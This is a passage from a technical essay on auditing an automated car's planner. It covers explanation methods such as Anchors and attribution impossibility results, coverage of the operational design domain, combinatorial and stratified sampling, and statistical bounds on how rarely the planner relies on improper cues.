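Anchors (Ribeiro et al., 2018) comes closest to what an auditor would want. It produces rules of the form "if these conditions hold, the model makes this decision", and reports the precision and coverage of each. Precision is how often the model makes that decision when the conditions hold, and coverage is the share of all cases that meet the conditions. In the terms above, precision is one minus the local loss and coverage is the local mass.

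For a planner that receives a list of objects instead of an image, an anchor might be "if the gap is under 12 meters and the car ahead has its brake lights on, brake", with 97% precision and 4% coverage. About 21,600 of 540,000 frames would meet these conditions, and an auditor could check directly whether the planner brakes in 97% of them.

*Nothing Else Matters* (2016), a forerunner of the method, describes the search, which adds one condition at a time, choosing the one that gives the highest precision, and stops when precision is above a target with high confidence. The algorithm estimates precision by querying the model on altered versions of the input that still meet the conditions. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) adds that the default implementation looks for the shortest rule instead of maximizing coverage, on the grounds that short rules tend to cover more.

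This breaks down on images. Each condition requires certain patches of the picture to be present, and practically no other frame contains exactly the same patches, so the coverage of real driving is close to zero. As Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg explain, Anchors gets around this by superimposing pixels from the explained image on other images. For the city car, that could mean the rear of a hatchback in the middle of a beach photograph. A precision of 97% on such composites applies only to the composites. *GANchors* (2019) uses a generative model to make the altered images more like the training data, but the condition is still a set of pixels that will not recur on the road.

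Writing the rule's conditions in terms of distances and brake lights would restore its coverage. But every frame would then need correct labels, and the rule would describe the planner only to the extent that those labels capture what the planner responds to.

### The impossibility theorems

Attribution scores can be unreliable even for small changes to the frame they explain. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its average output on a set of baseline inputs. It is linear if, for a model that adds up separate functions of each feature, every feature gets the score it would get alone. Both properties hold for SHAP and for Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from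 a baseline, such as a black image, to the input.

Suppose a planner's deceleration could depend only on the brightness of a billboard. By completeness, the score for brightness equals the deceleration in this frame minus the average over the baseline. If both are 2 m/s², the score is zero. A planner that always brakes at 2 m/s² would get that score, but so would one that jumps to 5 m/s² when the billboard gets slightly brighter, as long as its outputs on the baseline average 2 m/s².

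The general theorem needs two assumptions. The feature must be able to vary around its current value, with some baseline values outside the range of interest. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behavior inside that range with simple piecewise linear behavior elsewhere, which neural networks of reasonable size are. Any test that uses only the scores to decide whether the model responds to the feature then satisfies

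$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity is the chance that a test correctly identifies a model that responds, and specificity is the chance that it correctly identifies one that doesn't. Each is measured on the model in the class for which the test performs worst. A test with 80% sensitivity has at most 20% specificity, which is no better than guessing.

A worst case over all possible models may have little bearing on trained ones, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and used attribution scores to predict how the output would respond to changes in a feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients and two related local methods did better on some tabular datasets, but on the three image datasets every method was about as good as guessing. This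 casts doubt on heatmaps, although the features in the image tests were single pixels. A safety engineer cares about objects such as a billboard or a brake light, and scores summed over a whole object could be more reliable, but the experiments did not test this.

Averaging SHAP values over many inputs can still miss a feature that the model uses. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) constructed a model whose output clearly depends on a feature even though the feature's SHAP value is zero at every point in the data. SHAP evaluates the model on artificial combinations of features, where its outputs can cancel the effect. They propose shuffling each feature independently across the dataset before computing the values, and prove that a small average then justifies discarding the feature. This method suits tabular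 data better than camera frames, because shuffling every pixel separately produces colored static. A planner may well react in static to pixels that it ignores on the road, so the test would probably justify discarding very few of them.

Later work has mostly extended the negative result. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that the problem appears in much simpler models than Bilodeau and colleagues assumed, and that a single group of correlated features is enough to cause it. If a planner brakes only when two red lamps are lit together, each lamp alone should score zero and the pair should score one, but two scores of zero can't add up to one. *Sum-of-Parts* proposes scoring groups of features, which suits driving scenes fairly well.

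Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask what someone learns about a model from one explanation. They call an explanation informative if it makes the set of models that could have produced it less complex. Gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative if we know only that the model is differentiable, because it could behave in almost any way a short distance from the input. We learn more from the closest possible counterfactual, because it proves that no smaller change alters the decision. Practical algorithms usually run a local search, so they cannot guarantee that the counterfactual they find is the closest.

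### What access to the model adds

Günther and colleagues find two ways to make explanations informative. The developer can show that the model is simple or robust, for example that its output changes only gradually as the input changes, or guarantee that the explanation holds throughout a region around the input. Both usually require access to the model. The city car's makers have that access, but Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's auditor does not.

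A developer with access to the model can create test inputs instead of waiting to encounter them on the road. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly and calculate how many queries this takes for models whose output cannot change faster than their input. If a 5% change in a feature can move the output by more than 1%, their formula gives five random queries a 92% chance of detecting it. For ten pixels together, they estimate that a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so the method works for a few features but is infeasible for a whole frame.

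Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, search for the largest box around an input in which an explanation stays accurate. Their algorithm queries the model at points sampled from a box, then tries a larger box if the explanation holds at all of them and a smaller one if it doesn't. With $Q$ uniformly random queries, the chance of missing a serious failure is at most $e^{-QF}$, where $F$ is the share of the sampled region in which the explanation is nearly as bad as at its worst point. For example, 10,000 queries will almost certainly find the failure if $F$ is one in a thousand, but have only about a 1% chance of finding it if $F$ is one in a million.

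A developer with the network's weights can sometimes replace sampling with proof. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) computes explanations that a verifier has proved to hold for all pixel changes up to a set size, in one example 16 steps on a brightness scale of 255. When the verifier is inconclusive, the explanation may include more pixels than it needs. *FAME* (2026) describes the same limitation in faster methods based on approximate bounds, which can fail to certify a true explanation, though they never certify a false one.

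All of these guarantees are defined by distance in input values, while a claim about the ODD concerns shares of driving. A change of 16 brightness steps covers sensor noise and perhaps a thin cloud. The same junction seen from two meters further back differs by more than that at the edge of every object, so it lies outside the certified region. That region can contain a huge number of possible images and still have a local mass close to zero, because the car will never encounter most of them. To find out whether an explanation holds at the next junction, the makers need frames from there or realistic edits of the ones they have.

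## Choosing drives and frames that cover the domain

The makers of the city car have 540,000 frames, but nobody has checked which parts of the ODD those frames come from. Engineers usually check this by listing the attributes of the ODD, dividing each attribute into a few values, assigning every frame to the cell that matches its combination of values, and looking for empty cells. Coverage is the share of the ODD that the frames reach under that division.

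The city car's ODD has 243 cells, one of which might be "junction with signals, light rain, dusk, under 20 km/h, queue". If the frames fall into 160 cells, coverage is 66%. For a claim about braking, the makers should count braking maneuvers in each cell instead of frames, because a cell's frames may all show the car waiting at a red light.

Planners use the empty cells to plan further drives. Kroth, Martinez and Peters (2026), in *Towards Safer Cities*, describe this as a loop of comparing the ODD as defined with the ODD as recorded, planning drives to fill the gaps, recording, and comparing again. Planners can find cobbled streets or tram crossings in OpenStreetMap, a volunteer-maintained map, and can use the weather forecast. But temporary roadworks and the behavior of other road users don't appear in any such database, so the cars have to record them when they happen to occur.

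### Covering every pair of values

An ODD with 12 attributes of five values each has 5¹² = 244,140,625 cells. The makers' frames could reach at most 0.2% of them, even if no two frames fell into the same cell. Testers of ordinary software often deal with the same problem by covering combinations of a few attributes' values instead of whole cells. There are 66 ways to choose two of the 12 attributes, and each choice gives 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of values, so there are only 1,650 pairs to cover. A single frame contains 66 of them.

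| Values combined | Combinations to cover | Lower limit on the frames needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 5 |
| 2 | 1,650 | 25 |
| 3 | 27,500 | 125 |
| 4 | 309,375 | 625 |
| 6 | 14,437,500 | 15,625 |
| 12 | 244,140,625 | 244,140,625 |

*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines combinatorial coverage as the proportion of valid combinations of a given size that appear in a dataset. The word "valid" excludes combinations that cannot occur, such as heavy rain on a dry road.

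Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues tried this at the car-parts maker Bosch in *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets* (2020). They described a child crossing in front of a car with ten attributes, which allowed 9,216 combinations. Using a standard tool, they covered all 321 valid pairs of attribute values with 21 test cases. Random sets of 21 cases missed about 28 pairs on average, sets of 50 missed about three, and sets of 100 usually missed none. These draws came from the attribute table, where an icy road is presumably about as likely as a dry one, so ordinary driving would take much longer to reach the rare pairs.

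They also checked Cityscapes, a public collection of street images, by noting which of 34 kinds of object or region each image contained. The training images included 89.8% of the pairs and the validation images 82.9%. Most of the gaps in the training images involved labels such as "license plate" that had the same value in every image, so part of the shortfall came from the labeling rather than from where the cars had driven.

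Full pairwise coverage guarantees that each pair of values appears in at least one frame, but it can miss faults that need three or more conditions together. *Autonomous Systems*, a page by NIST, the US national metrology laboratory, describes a fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode that involved a white truck, a brightly lit sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car. A test set could contain every pair of these four factors without containing all four together in one frame.

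NIST reports that nearly all failures involve at most six factors. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2019) cites studies in which combinations of two to four inputs revealed more than 90% of software failures. These figures come largely from conventional programs with a limited number of separate inputs. A driving model takes pixels as input, so there is less reason to expect its faults to follow a predefined list of attributes. Tuncali and colleagues recommend adding random tests to find faults that depend on more factors than the chosen combinations include.

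The guarantee also depends on how engineers divide the attributes, as *M³-Test* (2026) points out for tests of models that answer questions about images. If the city car's makers merge light and weather into one attribute with nine values, pairwise coverage requires every combination of light, weather and traffic. Two manufacturers could therefore both report 100% pairwise coverage after very different amounts of testing.

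### Completeness and representativeness

A few dozen frames that cover every pair would not resemble ordinary driving. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two properties that the European aviation regulator expects of test data. Data are complete if the relevant combinations are present, and representative if conditions occur in the right proportions. The makers need representative frames to estimate how often the planner relies on a wrong cue. If they only want one counterexample to the claim that it never does, completeness helps more.

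Stefani and colleagues measure representativeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the expected share $P(x)$ of each value with its recorded share $Q(x)$:

$$D_{KL} = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Suppose the city car will do 70% of its driving by day, 10% at dusk and 20% at night, while the recorded shares are 90%, 5% and 5%. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.17. On the scale Stefani and colleagues suggest, a divergence below 0.05 is excellent, and one between 0.15 and 0.30 calls for targeted sampling or other mitigation. These thresholds are rules of thumb, not regulatory limits.

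The makers apply the measure to one attribute at a time, so it can miss underrepresented combinations. If 20% of driving is at night and 10% is in rain, and the two are independent, 2% of the 540,000 frames, or 10,800, should show rainy nights. But they could match both overall shares almost exactly even if only one frame showed a rainy night, and that frame would also satisfy pairwise coverage.

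### Coverage metrics for recorded driving

Besides leaving cells empty, the recordings can contain events that nobody has described. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, propose metrics for both kinds of gap. They use scenarios, which are stretches of driving of a known kind, such as another car cutting in. Type I coverage measures whether the collected scenarios include all relevant aspects of the ODD. Type II coverage measures whether the scenarios account for everything relevant in the driving data.

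For Type I, they label scenarios with tags and count the scenarios $N(l,c)$ that have tag $l$ and belong to category $c$:

$$\text{Coverage}_{\text{tag}}(n) = \frac{1}{n\,|L|\,|C|}\sum_{l \in L}\sum_{c \in C}\min\big(n,\,N(l,c)\big)$$

$L$ and $C$ are the sets of tags and categories, and $n$ is the number of scenarios required for each combination. With $n = 10$, a combination with four scenarios counts as 0.4 in the average and one with 4,000 counts as 1, so extra scenarios in a common combination can't make up for a shortage in a rare one. The Type II measures are the share of recorded moments that belong to at least one scenario and the share of nearby vehicles that play a main part in one.

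The metrics were tested on HighD, a set of drone recordings from six sites on German motorways. Treating each of about 110,000 vehicles in turn as the automated car yielded over 200,000 scenarios in ten categories, extracted using 18 tags.

| What they measured | Result | When it reached 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations of tag and category | 100% with ten scenarios required for each | As long as the requirement was no higher than 12, the count in the rarest combination |
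| Recorded moments | About 75% | After adding a category for driving with no vehicle ahead |
| Nearby vehicles | 100% in the car's own lane, up to 10 m ahead | Not at 15 m, where traffic jams brought in vehicles beyond the one directly ahead |

In the second row, adding one category to the list raised coverage from 75% to 100% with no additional driving, which shows how much the score depends on the list. De Gelder and colleagues warn that two categories as broad as "driving on a motorway" and "driving elsewhere" would cover every moment of driving, and that falsely detected scenarios can also raise the score. Their 18 tags cover the type, position, speed and maneuvers of vehicles, so the 100% in the first row doesn't measure coverage of rain or darkness.

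### Dividing continuous parameters

Speed, distance and brightness have no natural divisions, so engineers divide them into bands and pick a test value for each. Weissensteiner and Stettinger (2024), in *Explainable Safety Argumentation for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles*, study the uncertainty this adds. In their method, the share of the domain that a tested value covers equals the probability that the parameter falls in its band. A developer who uses a few wide bands can therefore claim full coverage after testing only a few values.

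They propose reporting the variance within the bands along with coverage. If the city car's speed is spread evenly from 0 to 50 km/h, a band of width $w$ has a variance of $w^2/12$. Coverage is 100% with either three or ten bands, but the typical distance between the car's actual speed and the tested speed falls from 4.8 km/h with three bands to 1.4 km/h with ten.

Weissensteiner and Stettinger place the bands with k-means clustering, an algorithm that groups values around a chosen number of centers, and use traffic data to find which values are common. In two scenarios at one intersection, this reduced the number of test cases by 83.23% and 75.89%, compared with treating all values as equally likely and aiming for the same weighted variance. The weighting gives common values more influence, so rare values can be grouped more coarsely. That is reasonable for estimating typical performance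 but a drawback when looking for a shortcut that appears only at unusual distances or speeds. The method also mostly treats parameters as independent, and Stefani and colleagues criticize it for not accounting for interactions between attributes.

An explanation from one frame can represent a whole band only if the planner relies on the same cue throughout the band. Cheng and Yan (2021), in *Testing Autonomous Systems with Believed Equivalence Refinement*, treat such an assumption as an expert's belief and split it in two when a new test case contradicts it. The city car's makers could do the same with explanations. If two frames from the same cell show the planner relying on brake lights in one and a low sun's reflection in the other, they should divide the cell, perhaps by adding the sun's height as an attribute.

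### Automatic labels and planner competence

Frames need labels before they can be assigned to cells. In *SCOUT* (2025), Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues automate the labeling for 68 types of traffic conflict, using 90,000 scenes from a fleet of automated vehicles. They fine-tuned a vision-language model on scenes labeled by a mostly automated annotation tool, used it to label 80,000 more, and trained a small network called SCOUT to reproduce the vision-language model's labels. SCOUT's input is features that the vehicle's perception system has already computed, not the video itself.

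SCOUT achieved an F1 score of 0.80, against 0.84 for the vision-language model that trained it. The F1 score combines precision, the share of reported conflicts that are real, with recall, the share of real conflicts that the model reports. SCOUT took 7.3 seconds per scene, while the larger model took 69.4 seconds and a person 10 to 15 minutes. At that speed, a developer could label a whole fleet's recordings, but the errors matter for rare cells. SCOUT's average precision was 0.82, so if its labels put five scenes in a cell, about one probably doesn't belong there. SCOUT may also share the perception system's blind spots, since all its information about the road comes from that system's features.

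Whether coverage predicts how well a planner drives is a separate question. Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025), in *What Did I Learn?*, tested this with a planner trained on recordings from Singapore and evaluated in Boston. They described each scene with nine patterns, such as approaching an intersection or following a vehicle, and counted how often the same combination of patterns occurred in the training data. The planner's estimated competence in a scene was

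$$\text{Competence} = \text{Coverage} \times (1 - \text{Complexity})$$

where complexity increases with the variety of objects, the number of obstacles, and the speed and closeness of traffic.

Higher competence was only weakly associated with smaller errors. Its correlations with four measures of error were between −0.087 and −0.103, so it accounted for about 1% of the variation. Braat and colleagues suggest that a planner can succeed in unfamiliar scenes and that the patterns may omit relevant parts of the context. The second suggestion seems plausible, since thousands of scenes matched none of the nine patterns, including one in what appears to be a parking lot. The patterns also don't describe which side of the road traffic uses, though it keeps left in Singapore and right in Boston. The study examined a planner's errors rather than the cues it relied on, but it gives little reason to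 trust a short list of conditions as a guide to what a planner has learned.

### Random, stratified and event-triggered selection

Confirming what a planner relied on takes work, so its makers can examine only some of their recordings. Suppose they have recorded 12,000 braking maneuvers and can examine 120. The car braked hard enough to trigger an event recorder in 120 of the 12,000, and in 30 of those the planner had relied on a reflection in the windshield. The other 11,880 maneuvers were gentle, and in 594 of them the planner had used the stopped car ahead as a proxy for the red signal.

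| How the makers select 120 maneuvers | Expected reflection cases | Expected stand-in cases | Share relying on a wrong cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.3 | 5.9 | 5.2% |
| All the event-triggered ones | 30 | 0 | 25% |
| Stratified: 60 hard, 60 gentle | 15 | 3 | 15% before weighting, 5.2% after |

Random selection gives the right share on average, but most of the explanations come from common situations. In this example, there is a 74% chance that the sample contains no reflection case. Random selection also draws only from the recordings, so if the test drivers avoided rush hour, the sample will contain little rush-hour driving.

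Event-triggered logs contain many difficult moments but leave out cases where the model relies on a wrong cue without causing an event. A model that stops for queues instead of red signals will stop smoothly as long as the two occur together, so the recorder never starts. HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), a report for the UK Department for Transport, discusses a similar problem with "dull" false negatives, where a vehicle fails to detect a pedestrian on the pavement and nothing happens because the pedestrian stays there. If one pedestrian in 1,000 goes undetected, one in 100 of those steps into the vehicle's path, and one in 100 of those encounters ends in a collision, there is one collision per ten million pedestrians. Testers can therefore estimate the detection fault from far less driving if they record every missed pedestrian instead of waiting for collisions.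 The SCOUT scenes were also biased towards events, because Yildiz and colleagues' pipeline kept only footage around interesting events, which it detected from signals such as deceleration and distance to collision.

Stratified selection divides the recordings into groups and draws a chosen number from each. This ensures that rare groups appear, but it makes the raw shares wrong, so the makers have to weight each maneuver by the inverse of its chance of selection. In the example, each hard maneuver represents 2 and each gentle one represents 198, which gives (15 × 2 + 3 × 198) / 12,000 = 5.2%. The estimate depends heavily on the three gentle cases, because one more or one fewer would change it by 1.65 percentage points.

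*TriDrive* (2026), a study of driver monitoring, combines the methods. Its main sample has 159 rated clips from around the systems' alerts and 40 from quiet periods. Drivers who contributed no clips could not be selected, so applying the results to them means assuming they resemble the others. The same is true of any empty ODD cell.

### Conditions and strategies

All of these methods start from a human-written list of conditions, but a shortcut can depend on something that isn't on the list. Suppose some of the test cars have a camera mount that leaves a strip of the hood in view, and those cars did most of the training drives in the old town's slow streets. The planner could learn to drive slowly whenever the hood is visible. All 243 cells could contain frames from both kinds of car, so coverage would be 100% even if the planner had learned this shortcut.

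A map vendor or a road paint supplier could matter in the same way. If one supplier's lane markings are glossier at night, the planner may come to depend on the gloss. Nobody will notice until the city changes suppliers, because the cell for dry nights on marked streets is already full.

The shortcuts that Lapuschkin and colleagues found in image classifiers were of this kind. A list of conditions for taking photographs would be unlikely to include source tags or border padding. In driving, Kroth and colleagues note that the higher camera positions on trucks and trams can make perception algorithms trained on passenger cars less transferable. They include the sensor setup in their description of a dataset, but such a description can only cover factors that someone has thought of.

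A strategy is a way of reaching a decision that recurs over many inputs. Strategies need not follow the boundaries between cells, because a model can use the same strategy in hundreds of cells and several strategies within one cell. Gagvani and colleagues found four clusters in a planner's features, none of which corresponded to weather or light. The two clusters for turns followed the route instruction, which is not an attribute of the city car's ODD.

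The makers can reduce the problem by recording the camera mount, map version and paint supplier for every drive. Three more attributes with five values each would raise the number of pairs only from 1,650 to 2,625. They can also assign cars to routes at random. An experiment by Gladisch and colleagues suggests that this helps with attributes that nobody has listed. They started with 420 test cases that covered every pair in a model of roads and lanes, then added road friction as if it had been forgotten. If all the old cases had normal friction, 63 new cases were needed to cover the new pairs. If friction had varied at random, the old cases already covered every pair in nine of ten trials, and the tenth needed one more case. But random variation only puts the unlisted condition into the data. If the makers hadn't listed camera mount, they still wouldn't know to compare explanations by it.

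DeepTest instead measures coverage inside the network, by counting active units. NIST considers it far from clear that this kind of coverage is significantly related to safety, and *M³-Test* cites an evaluation in which higher neuron coverage was not reliably associated with finding more defects. A count of active units also doesn't show which cue activated them, so grouping similar explanations is a more direct way to look for the model's strategies.

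## How many frames are needed and what remains unseen

The city car's makers have 540,000 attribution maps, and none shows braking that depends on a cue outside the road scene. This result can support only a claim that such reliance is rare. How rare they can claim it is depends on the number of independent observations among the frames, which is far smaller than 540,000.

### The bound from a clean sample

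If the planner relies on an improper cue in a share $p$ of frames, and the makers draw $n$ frames independently, the chance that none of them shows it is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, if no cases are found in n independent frames, the 95% upper bound on their rate is about 3/n. With 540,000 independent frames, the bound would be about 0.0006%, or one frame in 180,000. One confirmed case would raise the numerator from 3 to 4.7, and two would raise it to 6.3. The bound also assumes that the maps reveal every case. If the procedure finds only half of the cases, the bound doubles.

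### Frames from the same drive

The frames aren't independent. A reflection on the windshield from a low sun stays there for many frames, and the next drive may have none. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people in one household, and they correct for this by dividing the sample size by the design effect.

Let $m$ be the number of frames per drive and $r$ the correlation between two frames from the same drive. If each frame has variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of a drive's average is

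$$\frac{m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\,r\sigma^2}{m^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,\big[1 + (m-1)\,r\big]$$

The term in brackets is the design effect, the factor by which correlation inflates the variance relative to the $\sigma^2/m$ that independent frames would give. The actual number of frames divided by the design effect is the effective sample size, the number of independent frames that would carry as much information.

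The makers have 1,800 frames per drive. Even with $r$ as low as 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 1,799 × 0.05 = 90.95, so the 540,000 frames are equivalent to about 5,940 independent ones. The claim in the safety case is about braking decisions, so the table also shows the result for the 12,000 braking maneuvers, at 40 per drive.

| Unit | Correlation within a drive | Effective sample size | 95% upper bound |
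|---|---|---|---|
| Frames | 0 | 540,000 | 0.0006% |
| Frames | 0.05 | 5,940 | 0.05% |
| Frames | 1 | 300 | 1% |
| Braking maneuvers | 0 | 12,000 | 0.025% |
| Braking maneuvers | 0.05 | 4,070 | 0.07% |
| Braking maneuvers | 1 | 300 | 1% |

A cue that is fixed for a whole drive, such as a smear on the windshield, has a correlation of 1, so the drive counts as one observation however long it lasts.

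A correlation of about 0.05 would arise if a cue were absent from most drives but affected a random 5% of the frames in the rest. In a drive with the cue, it would almost certainly appear somewhere in 1,800 frames, so 300 clean drives imply that fewer than 1% of drives have it. The cue would then affect less than 5% of 1%, or 0.05%, of all frames. For a given $r$, no other pattern gives a weaker bound. If the rate of reliance varied more smoothly between drives, following a beta distribution, the same $r$ would give a bound of about 0.011%.

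More frames from the same drives therefore add very little to the effective sample size. Keeping two frames per second instead of one would raise it only from 5,940 to 5,970, and keeping one every 30 seconds would still leave 4,560. At one frame per second, splitting the same 150 hours into 600 drives of 15 minutes would nearly double it, from 5,940 to 11,750, if $r$ stayed the same.

Drives can be correlated too. Salako and Muhammad (2026) note in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that driving data can cluster by route and weather. The city car's data could also cluster by vehicle. If ten cars did all 300 drives and the planner's shortcut depended on how the camera was mounted, the makers would have ten independent observations and a bound of 26%.

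### Why a clean sample does not reveal the correlation

The makers can't estimate $r$ from their own result when every frame scores zero. The correlation is the variation between drives relative to the total variation, and both are then zero. A cue that would affect a whole drive leaves the same record as one that would affect scattered frames if neither occurs.

They can look for a related quantity that does vary, such as the share of relevance that each map places outside the road scene. If this share has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points over all frames, and the underlying drive averages have a standard deviation of 3 points, then $r = 3^2/10^2 = 0.09$ and the bound is 0.09%. This proxy's weakness is that extreme values may cluster more than ordinary ones do.

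Another proxy is the presence of the cue itself. Low sun might persist for most of a drive, while a billboard is visible for a few seconds, so the two call for different values of $r$. If an earlier version of the planner had a confirmed shortcut, the makers could also measure how that shortcut's cases clustered. A smaller $r$ gives a better-looking bound, so they should choose the proxy before calculating the bound and report the result for $r = 1$ alongside their own.

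### Prior confidence and doubts about independence

The 95% describes how often the method works, not the probability that this planner meets the bound. To get that probability, an assessor has to say how plausible it was, before the test, that the planner was good. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses conservative Bayesian inference, which requires only part of that prior belief and assumes the worst about the rest.

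In the simplest version, the assessor has confidence $\theta$ that the failure rate is at or below an engineering goal $\varepsilon$, and wants to know whether it is below a less demanding bound $b$. The least favorable belief that fits puts all the good planners exactly at $\varepsilon$ and all the others just above $b$. After $n$ clean independent trials, the confidence in $b$ is at least

$$\frac{\theta\,(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta\,(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)\,(1-b)^n}$$

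With the 5,940 effective frames, a bound of 0.05% and a goal of 0.01%, an assessor who was 50% confident in the goal beforehand ends up at least 92% confident in the bound. For an assessor who started at 10%, the minimum is only 54%. Prior confidence can come from other kinds of verification. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies the method to autonomous vehicles and finds that even limited prior knowledge can support useful conservative claims.

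If trials may not be independent, more clean results can eventually lower the worst-case confidence in a system. Salako and Muhammad gave an example of a classifier that could monitor a car's driving, with a required failure rate of 1% and a goal of 0.01%. When they allowed for correlation between successive results, each clean trial at first raised the worst-case confidence, but after enough trials it began to fall and eventually approached zero. A reliable system would produce a long clean run, but an unreliable one can also produce it during a long stretch of easy conditions, and under the least favorable belief this second explanation gains weight as the run gets longer.

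This is a worst case over all the beliefs an assessor could hold, and it is not a reason to delete failure-free data. But it suggests that the makers can't settle a doubt about easy conditions by collecting more drives of the same sort. Salako and Zhao also find scenarios in which a record with some failures gives more confidence than a failure-free one. This seems less strange if the failures are isolated, because isolated failures are evidence against clustering.

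### Bounds for each condition

An overall bound can hide a much higher rate of reliance on improper cues in one condition. If rainy nights make up 2% of driving, a planner that relies on an improper cue in 2.5% of rainy-night frames and nowhere else does so in only 0.05% of frames overall. An assessor might therefore ask for a separate bound for each part of the ODD.

The rule of three requires 3,000 clean frames for a bound of 0.1%. The ODD with 12 attributes of five values each has 1,650 pairs of values, so covering each pair 3,000 times takes 4.95 million appearances. Each frame contains 66 pairs, so this takes 75,000 frames.

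| Where improper reliance must be below 0.1% | Independent frames needed |
|---|---|
| The ODD as a whole | 3,000 |
| Each of 1,650 pairs of values | 75,000 |
| Each pair, with 95% confidence in all the bounds at once | 260,000 |
| Each of the 243 cells in the five-attribute ODD | 729,000 |
| Each of the 244 million cells in the 12-attribute ODD | 732 billion |

The third row accounts for the added risk of error from running 1,650 separate tests. If the true share were 0.1% in every pair, about 80 pairs would still produce clean samples of 3,000 by chance. Guarding against this takes about 10,400 frames per pair.

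All of these figures are minimums. The 75,000 frames suffice only if every value of every attribute appears equally often, which does not happen in ordinary driving. The makers would need 150,000 independent frames to get 3,000 from rainy nights, and 3 million to get as many from a pair of conditions that occur together in 0.1% of driving. Correlation between frames raises the requirement further. With the design effect of 91, even the balanced sample of 75,000 requires 6.8 million recorded frames, or about 1,900 hours of driving, and the makers have 150 hours.

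### Weighting by the operational profile

If the makers oversample rare conditions to fill these gaps, they have to correct for the oversampling when they state an overall frequency. Software testers do this with an operational profile, a probability distribution over the inputs a system will receive in use. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, point out that an ODD is like an operational profile without the probabilities. It lists conditions such as rain at night but not how often the car will drive in them.

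They define the probability of failure per scenario as

$$\theta = \int_{D} I(x)\, Op(x)\, dx$$

where $D$ is the space of scenarios in the ODD, $I(x)$ is 1 if scenario $x$ causes a failure and 0 otherwise, and $Op(x)$ is the operational profile. "Failure" can be any event the assessor cares about, so it can also stand for a braking decision that relies on an improper cue.

For a clean sample divided into conditions, the weighting has a simple consequence. Let $e_c$ be the share of future driving in condition $c$ and $q_c$ its share of the effective sample. The worst planner that could plausibly have passed puts all its improper reliance in the condition that the sample neglects most, so the bound becomes

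$$p \leq \frac{3}{n}\,\max_c \frac{e_c}{q_c}$$

In the earlier example, night makes up 20% of the car's driving but only 5% of the recordings. Its ratio of 4 is the largest, so the bound of 0.05% becomes 0.2%. The extra daytime frames do not improve it. If a condition is missing from the recordings, the formula no longer applies, and the planner could always be wrong under that condition.

*Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) applies the same kind of weighting to neural networks. It measures a classifier's robustness in many small regions of the input space and weights each result by the probability that an input in operation will fall in that region. These probabilities are difficult to estimate for camera images.

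Zhao and colleagues also use the profile to explain why coverage is a poor measure of the remaining risk. A study of large IBM systems found that more than 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", meaning each would cause a failure on average once in 5,000 years of operation. Testers could find and fix dozens of these without making the software noticeably more reliable. Fixing one five-year bug would help more, and ordinary operation is quite likely to reveal it.

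### Estimating what the sample missed

The makers may also want to know how many of the planner's strategies their drives never brought out. It seems impossible to estimate the frequency of something nobody has observed, but Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a way in their cryptographic work during the Second World War. The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once, $\Phi_1$, divided by the sample size:

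$$\hat{M}_0 = \frac{\Phi_1}{n}$$

Suppose the makers group their explanations and find 12 strategies that each appear in only one of the 300 drives. The estimated chance that the next drive contains a new strategy is then 12/300, or 4%. If the 12 strategies occurred in 12 different drives, a drive picked at random from the 300 has a 4% chance of containing a strategy that the other 299 lack. The next drive is compared with 300 drives instead of 299, so its chance of containing a new strategy should be about the same.

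The classical version assumes that each observation belongs to exactly one kind, but a drive can contain several strategies. With drives as the unit, the 4% is the expected number of new strategies in the next drive, and the chance of at least one is the same or a little lower. Frames would be a bad unit because a strategy that appears for four seconds in one drive occupies four frames, so a count by frames would not include it among the strategies seen once.

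Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, give a formula for the estimator's average squared error:

$$\frac{2d + s\,(1 - s)}{n}$$

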